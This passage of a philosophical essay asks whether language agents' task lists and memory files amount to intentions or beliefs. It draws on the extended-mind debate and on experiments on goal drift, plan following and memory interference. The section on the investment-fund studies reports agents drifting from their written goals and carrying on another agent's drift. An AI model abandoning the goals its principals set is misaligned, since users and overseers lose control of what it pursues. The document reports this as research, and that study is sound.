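The text up to the line break never mentions a rabbit. The same model can rebuild the plan from that text, but nobody could read the plan there the way one can read the museum's address in Otto's notebook. So an empty task list doesn't prove that an agent has no plans, and an agent with a written plan may have a different one in its activations. But an agent does have to save a plan for next Tuesday if the plan is to outlast the conversation.

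### Whether agents keep to written goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent started with a written instruction to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or, in other runs, to maximise profit. It could not do both with the available stocks. The agent then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to change. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to reducing emissions.

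Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs of the harder version, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones, although their instructions told them to do both.

The researchers concluded that agents drift mainly because they continue patterns in their context. The length of the text doesn't seem to explain the drift, since most of it disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies, but they call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

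Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget.

An agent with three quarters of its budget in the right stocks and a quarter in the wrong ones scores 0.25. When pressured to maximise something other than profit, every model except GPT-4o mini scored at or very near zero for 30 steps.

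The researchers then let the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. The written goal had not changed, but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the written goal. A second experiment, in a simulated emergency room, showed that the size of this effect depended heavily on the setting.

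In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions, without announcing the change, to require lower emissions. The messages now contained arguments for profit. The GPT and Gemini models immediately switched to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched.

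A model can keep its old goal without being committed to it. Qwen3-235B kept its goal but also adopted another agent's drift, so it may simply have continued whatever was in its context. Such inertia differs from stability in Bratman's sense, which allows an agent to notice when it has good reason to change course. The models that switched at once are no clearer a case of intention, since they may have been obeying the current instruction. A more informative test is to give an agent a history of actions that go against its plan and see whether it returns to the plan, as GPT-5.1 did. These models are all about a year old or older, so current ones may do better.

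### Removing and altering the plan

An agent's actions can also match a plan that it isn't using. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions contained a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the result. The researchers removed this plan, cut or added phases, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

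Without the plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the same phases in the same order, and GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code and changed it. When the plan put the code change before the test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Much of what looked like following the plan must therefore have come from training.

The written plan did have some effect, since all four models fixed fewer faults without it and more when reminded of it. Liu and colleagues also report that an incomplete plan did more harm than none. This result is harder to interpret because one model, DeepSeek-R1, often failed for a different reason. It wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 runs where the plan left out the test.

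In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents followed plans they had written themselves. Three models each planned a task and then carried it out one action at a time with the plan in view. A plan counted as followed only if the agent did every checkable step in order, though it could do other things in between. The models followed 12% to 45% of their plans on three sets of tasks (simulated household chores, web browsing and software repair) and 42% to 68% on a second set of web browsing tasks.

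Longer plans were kept much less often. On one set of browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73% of plans with fewer than four steps but only 10% of those with eight to ten. The model may have been just as committed to its longer plans, since an agent that carried out each step 80% of the time would complete 51% of three-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans.

The strict scoring also counts sensible changes as failures. Someone who takes a bus to the museum because the subway is closed still intends to go. These experiments are therefore good evidence that agents often depart from their written steps, but weaker evidence that they give up their goals. To tell the difference, we have to record why the agent departed from the plan and what it did next.

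Oota and colleagues got much better results when separate programs enforced the structure of each kind of plan, with the success rate on the household tasks rising from 48% to 92%. But if the harness makes the agent keep to its plan, it isn't clear that the agent itself is committed to it.

### Lists, deadlines and the extended will

People also get outside help with their commitments. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson extend Clark's ideas about the mind to self-control. They suspect that people who seem to have great willpower have often arranged their lives so that they need very little of it. Someone who wants to run every morning can put her shoes in front of the coffee maker, and someone who wastes time online can install software that blocks the web. Deadlines often work even when everyone knows they are artificial. In a study they cite, people completed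 difficult goals about three times as often when they had made specific plans for carrying them out.

The reminder every five steps in Liu's experiment works rather like the running shoes. Oota's enforced plans are closer to the ropes with which Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. If needing such help ruled out having intentions, hardly anyone would have them. Heath and Anderson go further, saying that external aids to thinking are often "more like prosthetics than tools".

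However, the procrastinators they describe already have a preference that the aids protect. Someone who leaves the dishes in the sink has reason to expect to regret it, because she would have preferred to wash them promptly, and she still has that preference if she loses her to-do list. A model's weights contain working habits, as Devstral-small's behaviour without a plan suggests, but not a preference for visiting this museum on this Tuesday. So if a language agent is committed to the visit, the list is probably a large part of that commitment and not just an aid to keeping it.

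Who arranged the help also matters. Ulysses ordered his own ropes, but a developer usually decides what a harness will enforce. An agent that sets itself a reminder to check the museum's opening hours on Monday has a stronger claim to being committed than one whose developer scheduled the check. And once Ulysses is tied up, we can no longer tell from the ship's course whether he still intends to sail past. To test the model's own commitment, we should therefore turn the enforcement off. We can leave it on if we are judging the whole language agent, because the harness is part of the agent. But if the harness sends someone to a closed museum because the visit is listed for Tuesday, the agent still lacks the sensitivity that Bratman's account requires.

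### One intention or a series of instructions

Suppose an agent writes "visit the museum on Tuesday" in its task list on Friday, and new sessions read the list on Saturday, Monday and Tuesday. We could say that one intention lasted from Friday to Tuesday, or that three sessions each followed an instruction left by an earlier one.

It isn't settled whether a model can form an intention, even within one session. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs, desires and intentions require stable dispositions to act. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but consider the evidence inconclusive. If models can form intentions, a written plan may count as one even if it began as an instruction. An employee whose manager tells her to visit the museum on Tuesday will normally intend to go.

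Whether a written plan counts as an intention depends on whether something maintains the plan between readings. If the bearer of the intention is the virtual instance, nothing does, and each session has to form its own intention. If the bearer is the language agent, the file persists between readings, but it is still an open question whether it plays the role of an intention during that time.

Counting a written plan as an intention is more demanding than counting a written note as a belief. Otto needs the museum's address only when he is thinking about the museum, but his plan to go on Tuesday also has to affect other decisions, such as which dentist appointment he accepts. If an agent books the dentist for Tuesday afternoon during Saturday's session without opening its task list, the plan hasn't ruled anything out, and the agent has a note of a plan without being committed to it in Bratman's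 sense. A harness that automatically loads the list into every session prevents this. Automatic loading made it harder to say that a virtual instance had looked up a memory for itself, but a plan can hardly constrain an agent's other choices without something like it.

It also matters whether each session accepts the plan or reconsiders it. If every session reconsiders whether Tuesday is a good day, the plan saves no deliberation. If a session takes the day as settled and thinks about tickets, it treats the entry much as Otto treats his notebook. We can check this by comparing how much of a session's reasoning is about whether to go with how much is about how to get there.

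The agent should also save the purpose of the visit. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, an agent that has to abandon a plan may still have the desire behind it, which can lead to a new plan. If the museum is closed on Tuesday, a session with a record that the user wants to see an exhibition ending on Sunday can choose Wednesday. Without that record, it may have to guess or ask. If later sessions treat the choice as settled, protect it from conflicting requests, and revise it in light of its original purpose, it seems reasonable to attribute a single intention to the language agent. If each session just carries out the plan as written, the plan is better described as a series of instructions.

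### Testing "visit the museum on Tuesday"

The agent can't walk to 53rd Street, so its intention would be to arrange the user's visit. Suppose that on Friday it found Tuesday and Wednesday equally good, chose Tuesday, and saved the line with a note about the exhibition. We then start a new session for each test, each from an identical copy of the agent's files.

| Role of an intention | What happens in the new session | Result that suggests an intention | Result that suggests only a stored line |
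|---|---|---|---|
| Settles a question | The user asks for a plan for the week | The agent plans around Tuesday | The agent compares Tuesday and Wednesday again |
| Resists reconsideration | A web page mentions that Wednesdays are slightly quieter | The agent keeps Tuesday | The agent switches to Wednesday |
| Yields to serious news | The museum announces that it will close on Tuesday | The agent looks for another day before the exhibition ends | The agent keeps Tuesday or drops the visit |
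| Rules out conflicting options | The user asks for the dentist's first free appointment, which is on Tuesday afternoon | The agent points out the clash or proposes another time | The agent books it without comment |
| Prompts reasoning about means | The harness starts a session on Monday without mentioning the museum | The agent checks tickets and the route | The agent does nothing about the visit |

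The news that Wednesdays are quieter should come from a web page because the user is entitled to change the visit. If the user asked to move it, an agent that agreed would be doing its job, so we would learn nothing about the agent's stability.

Each test also needs a control with the line deleted from the task list. An agent that checks museum tickets every Monday because a developer told it to would pass the last test without having any plan for Tuesday. In another copy, we can change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and see whether the agent's bookings and its answer about the dentist change to match. If they do, the agent is using the line, but we still don't know whether it is committed to the visit or obeying an instruction.

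An agent may well pass some of these tests and fail others. It might plan the week around Tuesday's museum visit when asked, but book the dentist for the same afternoon because the dentist request gave it no reason to open the list. It would then be using its plan when the museum comes up, but not to coordinate the rest of what it does. We should also look for things the agent leaves undone. If it moves the visit to Wednesday, it should cancel any tickets it has bought for Tuesday. The trading agents' trouble with selling their old stocks suggests that it could easily miss this step.

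## Judging the step from being used as memory to being part of the mind

Suppose an agent's notes contain the line "the museum is on 53rd Street", and the line passes every test so far. The agent finds it whenever the address matters, acts on it without checking, and corrects it when the museum moves. Someone who holds the embedded view can accept all of this and still call the line an external aid, because the tests measure only how much the agent depends on the text. Showing that the line is part of the agent's mind takes a further argument, and philosophers have attacked almost every step of that argument.

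### Whether connection is enough

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it is coupled to that person in a certain way. "Coupled" here means connected by some regular pattern of cause and effect. The paper opens with a joke about this inference, in which Clark's theory implies that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Adams and Aizawa argue that if carrying a notebook everywhere, using it often and trusting it made it part of someone's memory, then a rock treated the same way would be too.

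In the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Aizawa repeats two comparisons from their earlier work. The metal strip in a thermostat expands as the heater warms the room, but the expansion happens only in the strip, not throughout the heating system. The heart pumps blood to the kidney, but only the kidney filters it. A memory file could well be like the heart, because it supplies the network with text and the network does all the computing.

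The objection would defeat a case for Otto that rested on coupling alone, but the case also rests on the role that the stored address plays for him. The rock stores no address, so it can't play that role however much its owner trusts it. Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, adds that it isn't a confusion to argue that something people had regarded as a mere cause of thinking is really part of it. Zed Adams (not Aizawa's co-author Fred Adams) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy.

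Khan and Lipizzi give the same reply for language agents. They concede that no measurement of speed or reliability can show that a store is part of an agent's thinking. They claim that engineers already describe the context window as working memory, and that a fast enough store plays the same role. They acknowledge that this argument depends on a functionalist reading of "working memory". *The Library Theorem*, which accepts the parity principle for files, rejects the comparison between context windows and human working memory because the mechanisms are too different.

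In a passage Aizawa quotes, Clark finds it almost unintelligible to ask whether a pencil is "cognitive" by itself, because a single neuron isn't either. Aizawa replies that it makes sense to call the left half of the brain cognitive, and that the original argument was about processes, not objects. Clark's point seems right for small parts. Nobody would expect one cached vector to think, so a line in a file can't be ruled out as part of the mind just because it doesn't think.

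The remaining part of the objection is the demand for what Adams and Aizawa call a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive. They admit that psychology has no well-established account. Rowlands argues that the main objections to the extended mind all reduce to this demand, and he proposes his own account. On his account, a cognitive process handles information, has the function of making previously unavailable information available, and belongs to a subject. Opening a file to find the museum's address easily meets the conditions about information. Whether it belongs to a subject depends on which bearer we choose.

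Adams and Maher instead require the whole system to take responsibility for what its symbols mean. An agent that corrects a wrong address has begun to do this, but taking responsibility presumably also involves caring whether the address is right.

### Finding an Inga for the model

The reply from roles requires something to compare the text with. In Otto's case, the comparison is with Inga, who has the same kind of mind but keeps the address in her head. No one has described an equivalent of Inga for a language model, and there are at least three candidates.

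We could compare the text with Inga's own memory, and ask whether it does for the model what human memory does for people. Critics of the extended mind usually apply this standard, and few parts of a language model would meet it in detail.

We could also compare two copies of one model, one with an invented museum's address trained into its weights and the other with the same address in its context window. Both will give the right directions, but the address plays a somewhat different role in each. The trained copy has it in every conversation. And when Jeripity Venkata told five models to use their own knowledge, three nearly stopped using the sentence in the window, while the same instruction would presumably lead the trained copy to use the address in its weights. By this standard, text in the window falls short of parity. But the standard is a strange one for a fact the system has only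 just learned, because nothing a user says changes the weights, whereas something in Inga's head changes when a friend tells her about an exhibition.

The best comparison may be between a server that keeps the KV cache between a user's messages and one that keeps only the text. When the next message arrives, both give the same answer, apart from rounding differences. If the cached vectors were part of the system's memory on the first server, then the text served the same function on the second between messages. The resources inside and outside the network differ very little except in location and format, as the parity principle requires.

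This comparison is limited because it persuades only someone who already counts the cache as memory, and because the second server has to process the text before it can answer, just as Otto has to read his notebook. It also works better for a transcript than for a memory file, since a new session that opens a file usually has no earlier cache for the file to replace.

### Whether notes can mean anything on their own

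Adams and Aizawa also propose a necessary condition for a process to be cognitive, which is that it must involve some underived content. Words, stop signs and gas gauges have *derived* content, meaning that they stand for something only because people use them that way. Thoughts have underived content, which doesn't depend on such conventions. Otto's notebook entry means something only by the conventions of English, so it doesn't meet the condition.

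Clark replies that some thinking uses conventional symbols. A person solving a logic problem may picture two overlapping circles, where the overlap stands by convention for the things that belong to both groups. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention is only part of the mental picture's history. Nobody could have pictured a car before someone invented cars, but a mental picture of a car doesn't get its meaning from a convention.

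In his better argument, Clark imagines Martians who store images of printed words in their heads, and later call them up and read them. We would surely count that store as part of the Martian mind, although printed words have derived content. So he says Adams and Aizawa can demand at most a suitable link between the stored symbols and states with underived content, and Otto's notebook has such a link because Otto understands what he reads.

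It is harder to say whether a language model has any states with underived content for its notes to link to. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, points out that the philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction between derived and underived content in 1980 to attack the idea that a computer's symbols mean anything to the computer. If Searle's attack succeeds against language models, their vectors lack underived content just as their notes do, and there is no mind for the notes to belong to. Menary also objects that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how brain states get their content, which makes their test difficult to apply to anything.

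Their argument about brains can be checked against models. They say that we can't give a brain state its meaning by agreement, because we can only identify the state that carries a given thought by working backwards from the thought. They allow that this might change in some science-fiction future. It has partly changed for models, since researchers have located the representation of "rabbit" in a poem and replaced it with another. But the researchers learned what the representation stood for from its causes and effects. They couldn't have made it stand for carrots by agreeing that it should, so in that respect a model's vectors resemble brain states more than flags.

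English text might be a special case for a system whose processing was formed by training on it. Otto could see, want things and recognise people before he learned to read, and he reads by connecting the marks to what he already understands. A language model trained only on text had none of this beforehand. It receives everything as tokens, so its notes are more like the Martians' stored images than like a notebook in a foreign language. Training has also fixed how the model responds to each token. If English speakers agreed tomorrow to swap the meanings of "51st" and "53rd", the model would keep using them the old way until someone retrained it.

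This shows that the link Clark asks for is unusually direct in a language model, but not that the written words have underived content. By Adams and Aizawa's own point about cars, the conventions of English may be just the history behind the model's vectors, but they still make a line in an unopened file mean that the museum is on 53rd Street.

The condition also favors private codes over readable notes. Suppose a model tracking the envelopes came to write "lamp" for position 5. No convention gives "lamp" that meaning, so it would come closer to having underived content than the words "position 5" would. But if both notes do the same job, it is hard to see why the readable one should have a weaker claim to be part of the model's thinking.

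### Interference and the generation effect

Rupert's main objection in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* draws on experimental psychology. He argues that human memory has characteristic strengths and weaknesses that a notebook lacks, so psychologists have no use for a category that includes both.

One weakness of human memory is interference. In a standard experiment, people memorise a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then says that everyone has divorced and remarried, and asks the participants to learn the new couples. They learn the second list more slowly than the first, and more slowly than a list of all new names, because "Sally" keeps coming to mind when they try to remember that John is now married to Mary. Someone who writes both lists down avoids this problem, because she can answer correctly the first time by reading the second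 list.

One characteristic strength of human memory is the generation effect. People remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they invent a sentence connecting the two than if they read someone else's, like "the cow chased the ball". With a notebook, it makes no difference who invented the sentence, because the answer is on the page. Rupert concedes that someone could perhaps design a notebook that showed such effects, but he asks why they should be unavoidable for memories in the head and optional for everything outside it.

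Recent experiments have found strong interference in the context windows of language models. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of entries that kept changing the values of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", then asked for the latest value of each. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Nearly all the medium-sized models reached zero accuracy by 400 values, while the largest models stayed fairly accurate. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun held the input length constant, so longer text alone doesn't explain the decline.

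The wrong answers were mostly earlier values for the same category, the kind of mistake people make when they answer "Sally". But in the human studies that Wang and Sun cite, people's recall stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference, and it improves when they are told to disregard the old material. Telling the models that most of the earlier entries were out of date barely helped.

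*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gave 39 models a similar stream and asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. Average accuracy on the first value was 94% with 3 values per category, 96% with 50, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3% over the same range. In every model, old values interfered with recall of new ones more than new values interfered with recall of old ones. People usually show the opposite pattern, though this depends on the design of the experiment.

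Models also made different errors on the two tasks. When they got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value 56% of the time, but when they got the first value wrong, they gave no value 51% of the time. Larger models were better at recalling the first value, but size hardly predicted success with the latest one. The gap between the two tasks varied widely across models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Both models are now old, and Claude's result suggests that later models need not be nearly as weak at recalling the latest value.

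*Learning to Forget* (2026) blames the KV cache, because every old entry takes part in every attention computation and the model cannot selectively inhibit the stale ones. This is slightly too strong, since attention can give an entry almost no weight. But 300 values for "visual art" will have very similar keys, and little besides their order will distinguish them when the model looks for the latest one.

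*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found other similarities between models and people. Like people, the models falsely recognised words that were missing from a list but closely related to the words on it. They also showed the fan effect, in which a fact about something becomes harder to recognise as one learns more facts about it. But when the models had to produce the words themselves, their recall was nearly perfect, unlike people's. The paper also warns that computational models with incompatible assumptions can generate the same memory phenomena.

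These results weaken Rupert's objection to parity as it applies to the context window. By his own test, the window belongs with memory in the head, because the model had difficulty avoiding interference even when the researchers tried to help. But he could reply that the pattern is the reverse of the one in human memory, and that the interference arises when the network reads the text, not in the text itself. All 300 values remain legible, and a few lines of code could find the last one every time. That makes the vectors look more like memory than the words do, since the words look like something the model has trouble reading.

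Memory files support Rupert more clearly. If an agent replaces last week's exhibition with this week's in its notes, no old entry remains to interfere with the new one. If it instead adds a line each week without deleting any, loading the file at the end of the year will recreate the conditions of Wang and Sun's experiment, but until the file is loaded, the old entries can't interfere.

These experiments don't test the generation effect. To test it, we could have one copy of a model write a sentence connecting an invented museum with 51st Street, give another copy a different model's version, and hide each sentence among similar addresses. If the first copy found the address more often, we would then have to swap the sentences, in case the one it wrote was just clearer.

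### Choosing how closely the roles must match

Rupert considers the reply that human memory and notebooks both belong to a broader kind, "generic memory", which covers any access to stored information. He objects that a man who lived in a library would then remember everything in it, and that calling this memory explains nothing the man does. The philosopher Mark Sprevak argued that the difficulty of deciding how broadly to define a mental state creates a dilemma for functionalists.

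Functionalists want to allow for minds very different from ours, so they can't build the details of human psychology into their definition of belief. *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013) describes one of Sprevak's examples, an alien that stores its memories as ink marks inside its body. If the alien remembers things, by parity so does a person with a diary. But a definition loose enough to include every possible alien will also include far more than Clark and Chalmers wanted. An alien might have beliefs that it had never endorsed and rarely used, so the definition can't require the conditions they set for Otto's notebook. According to *Does functionalism entail extended mind* (2016), Sprevak concludes that merely picking up a book about stars could give a man the belief that our sun is smaller than Alpha Centauri A. A stricter definition would exclude the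 book, but it would also exclude Otto's notebook and the alien. Sprevak thinks the problem is functionalism itself.

Whether or not such an alien would evolve, engineers have built agents that store what they learn as text, so the choice of definition matters in practice for language models. On a loose definition of belief, an agent that downloads a 600-page guide to New York believes every sentence in it before opening the file. On a definition that requires human patterns of memory interference, the agent has no beliefs in its files, its context window or its weights. Anyone who thinks that a model believes what it learned in training but that its notes are only tools therefore needs a definition loose enough to include the weights and strict enough to exclude the notes. The differences between notes and human memory aren't enough to justify such a definition, because weights differ from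 human memory too.

*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, a reply to Sprevak, tries to avoid the choice by distinguishing what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a belief in particular. Human beliefs may be defined partly by their relations to other human states, such as consciousness and deliberate judgement. Martians would have their own set of states, defined by their relations to one another. An entry in a human notebook might then have the wrong relations to count as a human belief, and it has no relations to any Martian state.

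The reply works better for a language model's text than for Otto's notebook. If models have their own set of states, text could be central to it, since nearly everything a model does passes through text. It would be a mistake to expect those states to behave exactly like human beliefs, or to dismiss them because they don't. But someone would first have to show that the states are psychological, and the reply includes no method for doing that.

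*Does functionalism entail extended mind* also finds a tension in Clark and Chalmers's own position. They say that Otto has the belief, but also that he and his notebook form a new, hybrid system. If the hybrid holds the belief, the man with the book about stars need not have learned anything. The corresponding view for language models is that a saved address gives a belief to the agent but not to the model that reads it.

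### Counting only what is active

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts that Otto's notebook is on a par with his memory but denies that the notebook is part of his mind. The argument for including the notebook assumes that the standing beliefs in a person's brain are mental states. Gertler rejects this assumption to avoid counting the notebook's entries as mental too. On her view, only occurrent states, such as an active belief or a sensation, are mental in the full sense. Inga's unused memory of the address is mental only derivatively, because it could become active or shape active thought.

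Her main reason is that we can explain what Otto does by what he actively believes, without mentioning the notebook. He walks to 53rd Street because, on reading his notebook, he comes to actively believe that the museum is there. Twin Otto, who has "51st Street" written in his notebook, would also walk to 53rd Street if he misread his own handwriting. Another reason comes from a case in which Otto and his brother Ingo share one notebook and can't tell who wrote what. If its entries were beliefs, the two men would have literally the same beliefs, and neither would have the special access to his own mind that people are supposed to have.

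If a language model has a mind, Gertler's reasoning implies that the activations are part of it and the text is not. The result from Qasim and colleagues fits this reasoning very well. After they swapped the model's vectors, it answered "Canberra" to a question about France. Once the vectors are fixed, the words add nothing to the explanation of the next token.

However, Gertler's view would also exclude what is stored in the model's weights. An address that a model learned in training is as inactive as a line in a file until a forward pass uses it. Anyone who cites Gertler to show that a model's notes are outside its mind should be prepared to say the same of everything it learned in training.

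It is also hard to say how long a model's active states last. A person can hold the thought that the museum is on 53rd Street while she works out which station is closest. A model needs many passes to write out the same reasoning, and only the cached part of each pass's activations remains for the next. If only activations in the current pass count as active, no active state lasts through the whole inference, which leaves us close to Birch's view that there is no persisting interlocutor. Alternatively, we could count cached vectors as active while later tokens draw on them. The vectors for "53rd" would then be part of the mind during the sentence about stations and drop out when the conversation turned to lunch. That seems a fair description of having something in mind, but it makes the boundary of the mind change with every token.

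The shared notebook is less troubling for agents than for people. Dozens of sessions can load the same file at once, and if one language agent runs them all, it isn't strange that they share a belief. The idea of special access also applies less well to models, because engineers can read their vectors directly. However, the experiments on prefilled replies suggest that models have some access of their own to what they were going to say.

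### Complementarity

Some defenders of extended cognition never relied on similarity. Menary and John Sutton argue that people use outside resources because these *differ* from what is in the head, and that thinking sometimes consists of the two working together. This view is usually called complementarity, and Menary calls his version "cognitive integration". Rowlands explains that such a view predicts the differences Rupert cites. A written list helps someone remember two sets of couples because it doesn't suffer from interference.

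Menary also rejects the assumption behind the pencil joke that a thinker is already complete when she comes across a tool and her thinking spreads into it. He holds that people become the thinkers they are partly by learning to make and use public symbols. He cares about Otto's ability to write sentences down and retrieve them, not about the notebook itself. This view fits language models at least as well as people, since a model without any text has nothing to process.

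Unlike parity, complementarity predicts that notes will help a model most where they make up for a weakness in its vectors. For example, an agent that overwrites the old exhibition in its notes each week should do much better than one that keeps adding lines, and the gap should be widest for models with the most interference. Complementarity also changes which evidence to look at. If thinking includes working on symbols, then drafting, crossing out and reorganising notes is the best candidate for a part of the agent's thinking, and an address that sits untouched in a file for months is a weak one.

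The weakness of complementarity, as Rowlands admits, is that it gives up the simplest reason for calling the notes part of the mind. If the outside part needn't resemble anything in the head, defenders of complementarity need another reason to call it cognitive, so they again need a mark of the cognitive.

### The embedded view and the charge that the dispute is verbal

The embedded view predicts the same improvement from overwriting old entries, so that experiment wouldn't refute it. It differs from the extended view in how it explains an agent's behaviour. Rupert imagines that Otto stores a list of word pairs in his notebook while Sarah memorises hers, and that the two perform differently when quizzed. We explain the difference by describing how Otto looks things up, which we would miss if we treated him and his notebook as one unit. Similarly, if an agent sends a visitor to the wrong street,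 we want to know whether the file was wrong, the search missed the right entry, or the model misread the entry. Engineers need to separate these possible causes to fix the agent, whatever they think about minds.

Rupert added in 2004 that researchers in artificial intelligence want self-contained systems that work in many settings. For instance, they want a diagnostic program that can examine any patient, not one built as a single unit with a particular patient. Developers still want this of models, which they run in many different harnesses. But they also build agents that accumulate files about one user or project, and which may be of little use without those files. The embedded view gives the more useful boundary for predicting how well a model will do in a new harness, but to predict what one long-running agent will do tomorrow, we have to include its files.

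The best boundary seems to depend on what we want to predict, which may suggest that the dispute is only about words. Everyone could agree on what the file contains, when the agent loads it and what happens if someone changes it, and still disagree about whether to call the line a belief. Clark and Chalmers partly invite this reading, because they say they don't want to debate the standard use of "belief" and recommend a wider use that would be more helpful in explanation. Rupert asks whether the choice comes down to "picture-preference", although he thinks success in research could settle it.

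Gertler denies that the dispute is only about words, because the boundary of the mind is supposed to show what a self is, and much of philosophy depends on that. Her answer is convincing for Otto, who is a self whether or not we count his notebook as part of his mind. It is less convincing for a language model, because it isn't settled which of several candidates would be the self, or whether any of them is one.

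Someone who thinks the dispute is verbal would advise us to drop the word "belief" when we describe an agent and report the facts it was meant to summarise. Instead of writing that the agent believes the museum is on 53rd Street, we would write that its file gives that location, that it opens the file when someone asks for directions, and that it changes its route if we edit the line. This is good practice even if the dispute is not verbal. But if it is verbal, researchers should lose nothing by using either vocabulary. If studying caches, transcripts and files together as kinds of memory led to discoveries that people who studied them separately kept missing, the dispute would be about more than words.
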